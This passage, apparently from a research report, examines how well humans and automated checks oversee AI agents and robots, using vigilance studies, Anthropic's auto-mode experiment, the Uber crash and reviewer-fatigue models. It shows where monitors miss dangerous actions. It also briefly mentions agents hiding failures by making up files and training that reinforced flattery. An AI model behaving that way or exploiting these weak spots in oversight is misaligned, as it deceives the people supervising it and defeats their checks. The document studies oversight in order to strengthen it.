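Psychologists try to separate these explanations by measuring two things. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell dangerous items from harmless ones. The threshold is how much evidence the person wants before raising an alarm. If H is the share of dangerous items that the person reports and F is the share of harmless items reported by mistake, the standard formulas are

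sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher c means that the person wants more evidence. Applied to the overall results of Evans and colleagues, the formulas give:

| | Cancers found | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test session, 50% with cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |
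| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

The radiologists required more evidence in the clinic before flagging a possible cancer. Their sensitivity also appears lower there, but 50 cancers are too few to be sure. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) draws on much more evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true effect may be smaller, since the less precise studies tended to report larger shifts.

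The cause of the vigilance decrement is less clear. Over a long watch, people usually raise their threshold for reporting a signal, perhaps because they at first expect too many signals and then learn how rare they are. A 1978 analysis of 30 studies supported this explanation. A later analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity often fell too. Critics replied that the drop in sensitivity could be a statistical illusion, because false alarms already close to zero cannot fall further. Some of the latest work instead points to lapses, moments when the person isn't paying attention at all. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case, which seems right given how much the tasks differ.

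Rest can restore a reviewer's attention, but it doesn't make danger more common. A well-rested reviewer who has correctly learned that nearly everything is safe will still tend to approve.

### Making danger seem less rare

If rarity raises reviewers' threshold for reporting a danger, planting harmless test dangers among the real work should lower it. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce missed rare targets, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people detect more of the rare ones, but they also increased false alarms.

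In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the tests through the work instead. Their 102 student participants looked for a T among L shapes, and 10% of the real screens contained one. For about half the students, the researchers mixed 50 test screens, each with a T, into 250 real ones and showed the answer after each test. The students then found more of the real targets, without a significant rise in false alarms. Bursts of tests in the middle of the session worked about equally well.

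When people had to look for two kinds of target, how much the tests helped them find each kind depended on how often the tests included it. Tests with simulated collisions might therefore do little to help a supervisor notice a badly loaded shelf. This is a serious limit for a system whose behaviour keeps changing. Many airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Even if such tests did not improve detection, an organisation could use them to keep track of roughly how often its reviewers catch the kinds of danger it plants.

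Feedback has to be chosen with care. Mackworth's observers did better when they knew how they were doing, but Caruso and colleagues found that when targets are rare, feedback after every item is associated with a larger rise in the threshold for reporting one. Most of that feedback confirms that people were right to report no target, so they learn not to expect one.

### The 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed the user's permission before it edited files or ran commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", where software decides which actions may run, the default for most individual and team plans.

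Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the check:

1. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check, because reading changes nothing and programmers can review and undo edits.
2. For most other actions, a language model reads the user's requests and the agent's commands. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions.
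3. The model first gives a quick yes or no. If it would block the action, it considers the case again more carefully.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software escalates to the user.

The second look involves the same trade-off as setting a blocker's threshold. It cut the share of ordinary actions blocked by mistake from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

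To compare this check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command but never ran it.

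The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people refused six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

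Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (six of 116). If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. Some commands may have looked less dangerous to both. A human reviewer behind an automated one may therefore add less than the person's overall catch rate suggests.

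Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but about 5% of the time once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well at any point in the session.

### What people approve in ordinary use

In Anthropic's records of normal use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate doesn't measure how many unsafe commands they catch, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if 999 in 1,000 were safe. The figure is worrying mainly because it is consistent with the experiment, in which people approved most of the commands they should have refused.

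The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a larger piece of work, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. A plan concerns what they want from the work, whereas a permission prompt interrupts them in the middle of it, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users may reject a plan only because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that people would catch more dangers by reviewing plans. It does suggest that they give more thought to a few important decisions than to a stream of small ones.

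Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check on what the software does.

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model judged how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different tasks. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm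 occurs overall.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The testers were not working on their own code and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment mattered. A programmer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The radiologists missed more cancers in their real work than in the test session, so real stakes don't guarantee better detection.

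Anthropic also sells the product that contains the automated check, so it had a commercial reason to show that users could safely stop approving commands. It chose the dangerous commands and published only the overall results. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. But in a comment on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the check still misses 11% of the dangerous commands, and he favours keeping agents away from harmful data and tools in the first place.

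The fall from 17% to 5% is the least certain result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised the timing of the swap. People who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been more common among the testers who reached 50 prompts.

This could produce the whole decline. Suppose, as an extreme example, that some testers read every prompt and always catch the danger, while the rest never do. If careful readers make up 17% of those tested early and 5% of those tested late, the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% even though nobody has become less attentive. Anthropic could rule this out by choosing the moment of the swap at random for each tester in advance and making sure that everyone reaches it. The vigilance research suggests that some of the decline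 is probably real, but how much is uncertain.

The low overall catch rate of 13.6% is more reliable, since chance alone could shift it by only about two percentage points in either direction. Even if programmers at work were three times as good as the testers, they would catch only 41% of the dangerous commands. The experiment is therefore good evidence that routine approval of single commands is weak protection, though the 13.6% rate should not be generalized to all human reviewers. A person who sees only a few commands, has time to read them and knows that each one matters may do far better.

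The automated check's 89% does not apply everywhere either. The check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code actually attempted inside Anthropic, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the work's history.

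At an 89% catch rate, the check would let through about 110 of 1,000 dangerous commands, compared with about 864 for the testers. Anthropic still says the check is no substitute for careful human review of important systems, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### One operator in a test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was still under development, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported on its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

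The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second at that point, because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, so avoiding a crash in an emergency depended almost entirely on the operator.

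The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down towards the centre console for about a third of the trip. The operator looked down for the last time about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

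This was distraction, not simply the tiredness that Mackworth studied. The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to watch a system less carefully when it usually works. When a car drives well for hours, its operator gets little reward for watching the road and can always find something more interesting on a phone.

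About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators in each test car to one. The second operator had mainly recorded events for the engineers, but could also watch the road and notice if the driver stopped paying attention. The cameras could have shown managers that operators were using their phones, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The Board found that removing the second operator made the effects of this poor supervision worse.

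Uber later went back to two operators and added a system that monitored their attention in real time. Such a system can detect that an operator has looked away from the road, but not whether an operator who is looking at the road has noticed the danger.

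## How does the reviewer's expertise change the protection?

Experts help a system do better work, but researchers have hardly measured whether they also stop more of its dangerous actions. In one experiment, experienced people gave a stuck robot better help than novices did, but waited longer before stepping in. Waiting is sensible when a robot is only wasting time, but could be fatal when the robot is about to hit someone. Expertise may also fade once a machine does most of the work.

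### Three kinds of expertise

A warehouse supervisor may know the work, such as how much weight a shelf can bear. The supervisor may also know how the robot usually behaves, for example that it often stops at a corner for ten seconds and then carries on. Or the supervisor may be skilled with the controls and able to stop the right robot without hunting for the button.

To avert a danger, reviewers have to see it, recognise it, act in time and have a safe alternative. Knowing the task mainly helps them recognise the danger and choose the alternative. Knowing how the robot tends to behave helps them judge where to look and how long they can safely wait. Skill with the controls makes them faster and lets them carry out the alternative.

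Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose a supervisor succeeds 99% of the time at each of three steps (seeing a danger, recognising it and choosing an alternative) but is new to the controls and acts in time only 80% of the time. The catch rate is then about 78%, and more knowledge about shelves cannot raise it above 80%. If practice with the stop button raised the 80% to 99%, the catch rate would rise to about 96%. None of this expertise guarantees attention, since the radiologists who missed 30% of the planted cancers in their clinic were experts.

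Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to separate knowledge of the task from skill at programming. The company analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code and had a language model rate how well each user knew the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert by stating exactly which rules a bookkeeping script had to enforce. Novices achieved success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the figures were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Having a software job made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people with such jobs succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for others.

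These figures measure success rather than safety. The model also rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so it may have rated some users as novices because their sessions went badly.

The experts also had more to supervise. Each of their prompts set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. If every action is equally likely to be dangerous, an expert who misses the same share of dangerous actions as a novice lets through more than twice as many per prompt.

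### Four tunnels

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in which 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems. The researchers recorded the robot's movements in advance, so everyone saw the same events until they stepped in. People could step in once per mission, by placing a waypoint on the map. The mission then stopped, and the researchers later ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered. They compared each person's timing with a reference moment, ten seconds after the robot got stuck at a planned failure point.

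The researchers sorted people into three groups after the study, based on what they reported about their experience.

| | Novice (11 people) | Intermediate (11) | Experienced (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Little or no robotics or AI | Some robotics or AI, new to this simulator | Long use of the simulator, or long experience in robotics and AI |
| Timing | Earliest | Later, nearer the failure | Later, nearer the failure |
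| Waypoints | Often pointed the wrong way | Often pointed the wrong way | Led the robot away from the trouble |
| Ground covered afterwards | No clear gain over the robot alone | More than the robot alone | Most |
| Confidence out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

The intermediate group timed their help like the experienced group but often aimed it like the novices. Perhaps people learn patience from general knowledge of robots but need experience with this particular robot to find a way out. Confidence was a poor guide to ability, since novices rated theirs about as high as experts did, though only 19 people gave ratings.

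In the third mission, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its planned mistake came near the end, when it went back down a long tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. The robot was moving steadily and seemed to be doing well, so a person had to understand the mission's goal to see anything wrong.

The differences between the groups are less certain than they look. Only five people were experienced, and the statistical tests treated each of the 108 interventions as if it came from a different person, although each person made four. Someone who always steps in early therefore counts four times. The experienced group also had both knowledge of robotics and practice on the simulator, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

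### When waiting is dangerous

The planned failures in these missions delayed the robot, mostly by getting it stuck. Waiting did little harm and gave the robot a chance to free itself. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds for this reason.

A simple rule shows when waiting makes sense. Let p be the chance that the robot will correct itself, D the damage if it doesn't, and C the cost of stepping in. If the person can prevent the damage now but not later, they should step in when

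(1 − p) × D > C.

Suppose a stuck robot frees itself 80% of the time, loses three minutes if it doesn't, and loses one minute if a person steps in. Waiting loses 0.6 minutes on average, so the patient expert is right to wait. Now suppose a robot is rolling towards a worker and brakes in time on 999 approaches out of 1,000. The expert is right that the robot will probably stop, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of crushing someone is far worse than losing a minute by stepping in.

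Experience may even make the expert too trusting. If the robot fails to brake once in 1,000 approaches, a supervisor who has watched 500 of them has a 61% chance of never having seen a failure. A novice who stops the robot whenever anything looks odd would prevent more injuries here, but would also make many needless stops.

Someone who knows the robot well may instead recognise the first sign of real danger and act before a novice notices anything. Jiang and colleagues' missions can't settle this because they did not test a situation in which delay would hurt anyone. A direct test could include a slope where the robot sometimes starts to tip over, and count how often each group stops it in time.

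### A skilled operator and an unskilled one

When a robot learns from its operator's corrections, an unskilled operator can make the robot's own behaviour less skilled. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, tested this with two operators and a robot arm that had to push a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average, and the unskilled one needed 125.

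Their learning method, SiLRI, does not trust the operator equally everywhere. It estimates how much the person's actions vary in each state and uses this to limit how far the robot may depart from them:

distance between the robot's action and the person's average action ≤ κ × σ(s).

Here σ(s) is the spread of the person's actions in state s, and κ is a fixed number that sets how strict the limit is. People pick up a decorative knot much the same way every time, so the robot has to stay close to what they do. When they try to hang the knot on a small hook, their movements vary a lot, so the robot may rely more on its own estimate of what works. If the robot exceeds the limit in a state, the software gives imitation more weight there.

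Between 50 and 60 minutes into training, robots trained with SiLRI succeeded about 74% of the time, averaged over the two operators. With HG-DAgger, which only copies the corrections, the average reached 63% after an hour, with an uncertainty range that extended down to 40%. So SiLRI seems to have made up for some of the missing skill. But each operator trained each method only once, so part of the difference could be luck.

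The method also treats consistency as a sign of quality. The novices in the tunnel study varied less in their timing than the more experienced people, yet their help was worse. If an operator always swings the arm too close to people's heads, the robot will learn not to stray far from that habit.

Zhao and colleagues found that operators also need to know when not to step in, because frequent corrections of small mistakes made the robot too dependent on help. Under their written procedure, operators leave the robot alone the first time it goes badly off course, until the attempt times out. If this happens twice in the same place, they step in earlier on the next attempt. This is reasonable for an arm that software confines to a small space above a table, but in a warehouse it could mean letting a robot make the same dangerous attempt twice.

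### Do experienced users watch better, or less?

People who use a software agent for months also change how they supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users of Claude Code by the number of sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next), and experienced users interrupted about 9%. The data end in early 2026, before Anthropic made software checks the default.

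Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they shift from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rising interruption rate suggests that at least some experienced users are still watching, and that they may have learned which moments need attention.

But the interruption rate could rise without anyone watching more carefully. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and rarely needs to interrupt. If people interrupted 1% of turns when they approved actions by hand and 21% when they didn't, the overall rate would be 5% with 20% of sessions running without approval, and 9% with 40%. That would reproduce the whole rise even if no user had become better at noticing trouble. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that new users may approve actions by hand only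 because that was the default setting.

The reasons for interrupting don't settle the question either. In about a third of cases, users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, and those corrections could include stopping something dangerous. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted.

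To tell whether experienced users are overseeing more effectively or becoming complacent, a company would need to know what share of dangerous actions users stop at each level of experience. It could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands at random moments and follow the same people from their tenth session to their 750th. Users who were getting better at supervising would catch more of the planted commands while approving fewer actions, whereas users who were becoming complacent would catch fewer, however often they interrupted for other reasons. Following the same people would avoid a weakness of the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which careless people may have been more common among those tested late.

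### Losing the skill

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is least prepared when the machine needs help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to software agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

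The same problem affects robots that call for help only when they are unsure. A better robot calls less often, which saves the supervisor time but also gives them less practice. The remaining calls will tend to be the hard ones, which the supervisor will be less prepared to handle.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. The software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19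 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Doctors with that much experience probably did not forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it. Such a habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients examined without the software would face the same risk of a missed adenoma either way.

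There are other possible explanations. The study did not assign doctors at random to use the software. The doctors may also have been busier, because the centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The increase was partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

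In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect lasts after the software is removed. Thirteen Norwegian doctors worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
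|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it arrived. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one.

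The effect on beginners may differ because they are still building skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with detection software later did better on quality measures, though the study covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Skill loss is a plausible risk for overseers, but nobody has yet shown how large the loss is or how long it lasts.

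The loss of skill may be greater with software agents. A doctor whose screen highlights growths during a colonoscopy still handles the camera and examines the bowel, but a programmer whose agent writes all the code may lose practice at the whole job.

### Keeping overseers capable

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy and recommend using several together:

- **Friction.** Before seeing the agent's recommendation, people write down their own judgement, so that the agent's answer doesn't sway them.
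- **Better-chosen decisions.** People review a finished batch of related changes together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement.
- **Monitoring.** The organisation looks for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It also plants known errors and gives people a break or retraining if they miss them.
- **Practice.** People regularly do the underlying work without AI.
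- **Schedules.** Breaks, shifts and changes of task keep people alert.
- **Roles.** Overseers know the task, don't benefit from approving the agent's work and have no output targets that discourage careful checking.

Regular practice is the most direct remedy for skill loss. But a person doing the work by hand is slower and makes mistakes, so a warehouse might do better to use a simulator. Planted errors don't preserve skill by themselves, but they can reveal a decline before an accident does. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. They drew these remedies from earlier research and did not test whether the full set raises the catch rate for agents.

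One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people judge the results a search engine gives them, while with an agent they authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also worry that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The Norwegian trial offers some support for the view that people will adapt, at least to a tool that leaves the doctor in charge of the examination.

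Live learning could make any decline worse. If a company rewards its agent for approvals, and tired or unskilled users approve whatever sounds confident, training will reinforce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users will then notice fewer problems and approve even more. This is only a prediction, but the GPT-4o update that made OpenAI's model flatter users shows that training on users' reactions can reinforce the wrong behaviour.

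### Overseeing a system that does the job better

Even an overseer who keeps all their skill may end up supervising a system that does the job better than they can. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the trained robot plugged in a USB connector faster than the people who had taught it.

As the system improves, a smaller share of a reviewer's objections are justified, even if the reviewer's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a reviewer judges each action correctly 95% of the time, whether the action is right or wrong. If 10 of 1,000 actions are wrong, the reviewer objects to about 9.5 of them and to 49.5 of the 990 correct ones, so about one objection in six is justified. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, about one objection in 50 is justified. The reviewer may then stop objecting, even to the action that is wrong, as happens with other rare dangers.

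The protection therefore depends on what happens after an objection. If the reviewer's choice replaces the system's, a weaker reviewer can easily make things worse, as in the third tunnel mission. An objection can instead pause the system while someone runs a test or asks a colleague, but only where pausing is safe. The 49 false alarms then take some time, and the justified one can still prevent a catastrophe.

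Checking a result can take less skill than producing it. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it, test it and compare versions before releasing it. In medicine or law, checking an answer may take as much expertise as giving it. Even in software, tests have limits. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They also cite evidence that agents sometimes hide failures, for example by making up files. A reviewer who can't judge the work directly needs evidence that the agent did not produce, such as the firewall alerts that exposed ROME's behaviour.

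How well a weaker reviewer can protect people also depends on when the danger becomes visible. Someone who could never plan routes for 100 robots can still see that one of them is about to hit a colleague. But if the danger lies in a long plan that the reviewer doesn't understand, a brilliant plan and a disastrous one may look equally strange. The company must then either limit the system to plans its reviewers can follow, losing some of the benefit of a better system, or run plans that nobody has really checked.

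## Does more human review always give more protection?

When reviewers miss dangerous actions, sending them more of what the system does can make the problem worse, because each harmless action they check uses up attention they may need later for a dangerous one. But sending them less helps only if software can identify fairly accurately which actions to leave out.

### A reviewer with a limited capacity

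Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, imagines the same coding agent asking its reviewer about five actions a day in one setup and about 500 in another. By the 300th routine request, the reviewer may be approving everything out of habit, so 500 checks may not be safer than five.

Turan models this reviewer with a simple formula. The chance of catching a danger in the nth action of a session is

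r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 actions. Each further review lowers the chance by two percentage points until it reaches 20% at the 65th action, where it stays.

Suppose that one dangerous action sits at a random place in the queue. The chance of catching it is the average of r(n) over all the places:

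| Actions in the queue | Average catch rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 100% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 500 | 27% |

In a queue of 100 actions, the first 25 places add 25 percentage points to the reviewer's chance of catching the dangerous one, the next 40 add 23.6 and the last 35 add 7, for a total of 55.6%. The reviewer does four times as much work as with 25 actions and is much less likely to catch the dangerous one.

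A short queue has its own risk, since the dangerous action may never reach the reviewer. Turan's simulation counts both kinds of miss, using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. A language model, helped by some fixed rules, scored each action for risk, and every action above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer.

| Capacity C | Safest share to escalate | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed when escalating everything |
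|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, more review made the system less safe. Escalating every action let 57% of the dangers through, while escalating only 64% of actions let 42% through.

However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary work. People demand more evidence before objecting when danger is rare, so removing harmless actions from the queue might help real reviewers in a way that Turan did not model.

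Even the labels are open to dispute, because Turan alone decided which actions counted as dangerous. Three simulated reviewers, played by a language model, judged the same actions and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less.

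The order of the queue matters as much as its length. If the reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw all 83 dangerous actions before any harmless ones, escalating everything would let only 37% of the dangerous actions through, fewer than the best setting in the simulation. In this model, extra reviews do harm only when the reviewer has to check harmless actions before dangerous ones. But sorting the queue perfectly would require a perfect filter, and a coding agent that needs approval to continue can't wait until the end of the day for its request to be reviewed.

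### Deciding who handles each case

Turan took the idea that reviewers tire from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method, FALCON, decides for each case whether software or a person should answer. Earlier methods treated the person as equally reliable all day. FALCON counts the cases the person has already handled and maximises the number of correct answers while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits.

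FALCON's fatigue curve has a warm-up followed by an S-shaped decline. In one example session of 200 cases, the person starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% after ten cases, falls to 85% by the 75th, and eventually levels off at 70%. FALCON can therefore save the person for hard cases early in the session and give more of those cases to the software later.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images with simulated experts. Averaged over different ways of splitting the work, it was right 74.0% of the time on everyday photographs, against 71.0% for the best earlier method. It gained about 1 to 1.5 percentage points on the other three sets. Tracking fatigue helped most when the expert tired fastest. In tests on the photographs with the fatigue pattern known in advance, FALCON's lead was 0.8 points when the expert hardly tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.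 But FALCON counts every wrong answer equally, so a method with a higher score could still miss more catastrophes.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses errors with unequal costs and limited staff. If one fraud analyst is better than all the others, a rule that picks the best person for each case will send that analyst every case, which is more than one person can review. The paper's method, DeCCaF, learns from past decisions how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. It then assigns a whole batch at once, such as a day's cases, to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's limit.

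DeCCaF was tested on bank account applications with teams of nine simulated analysts. In the main version, missing a fraud cost about 18 times as much as rejecting an honest customer. Across all versions, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. However, the simulated analysts never get tired. A manager has to choose the daily limit, and DeCCaF can't determine whether 50 cases is too many.

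### A few people and many robots

A warehouse supervisor faces the same problem when several robots need help at once. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 learning robots with ten supervisors, each of whom could help only one robot at a time. The supervisors were programs that had already mastered the tasks.

At every step, their best rule ranks robots that have failed and need a reset first, then robots that are unsure what to do, then robots that are likely to fail soon. Early in training, the rule leaves failed robots where they are so that supervisors can teach the others. Robots with a priority of zero get no help even if a supervisor is free.

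Hoque and colleagues judged the rules by how many tasks the fleet completed per unit of supervisors' time. By this measure, their rule did up to 8.8 times as well as the alternatives. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, it still did better, but only slightly.

This is a measure of output, and a safety manager would probably rank the robots differently, putting one that is about to hit someone ahead of one that has already fallen over and can often wait. In one simulated task, in which a robotic hand had to turn a cube, the rule also led to more dropped cubes than the alternatives did. Hoque and colleagues suspect that quick resets gave the unskilled hands more chances to drop the cube. Human help can thus increase the number of dangerous attempts by keeping a poor learner running.

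The simulation also assumes that supervisors understand each robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay. Even then, a fleet needs more supervisors than it uses on average. If each of 100 robots needs help 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that more than ten need it at once is about 1%. If each needs help 10% of the time, ten supervisors are just enough on average, but the chance that some robot has to wait is about 42%. A learning fleet is likely to need the most help at the start, when its robots are also most likely to do something dangerous.

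### Ways to spend limited attention

Choosing which actions to review by how much damage they could do is the most direct way to protect against catastrophe. Suppose a command to delete a temporary file has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a mistake means ten minutes of lost work. A command to delete a customer database has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but a mistake means 10,000 minutes of lost work. The expected loss is one minute for the file and ten for the database, so the reviewer should give priority to the database command even though it is much less likely to be wrong. The case for review is even stronger if nobody can restore the data.

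Claude Code already follows part of this rule by letting the agent, without a check, read files and make edits that users can undo. Anthropic's experiment did not test whether reviewers catch more when they see only irreversible actions, so that benefit is still unmeasured. Recognising irreversible actions also takes care. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which agents that received no confirmation tried again, and in 53% of trials this repeated an action in an outside system. A retry looks routine, but it may send a payment twice. In another test the paper cites, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when every write request was given a unique key that let the receiving system recognise repeats. Measures like this save reviewers' attention by leaving them fewer dangerous actions to catch.

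Software can also escalate the answers it is unsure about to a person. How well this works depends on whether the software is less confident when it is wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show this in *READY or Not*, using 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence, and a policy determined which answers a clinician should review. The policy had to reach 76% reliability on cases that the researchers had not used to choose it.

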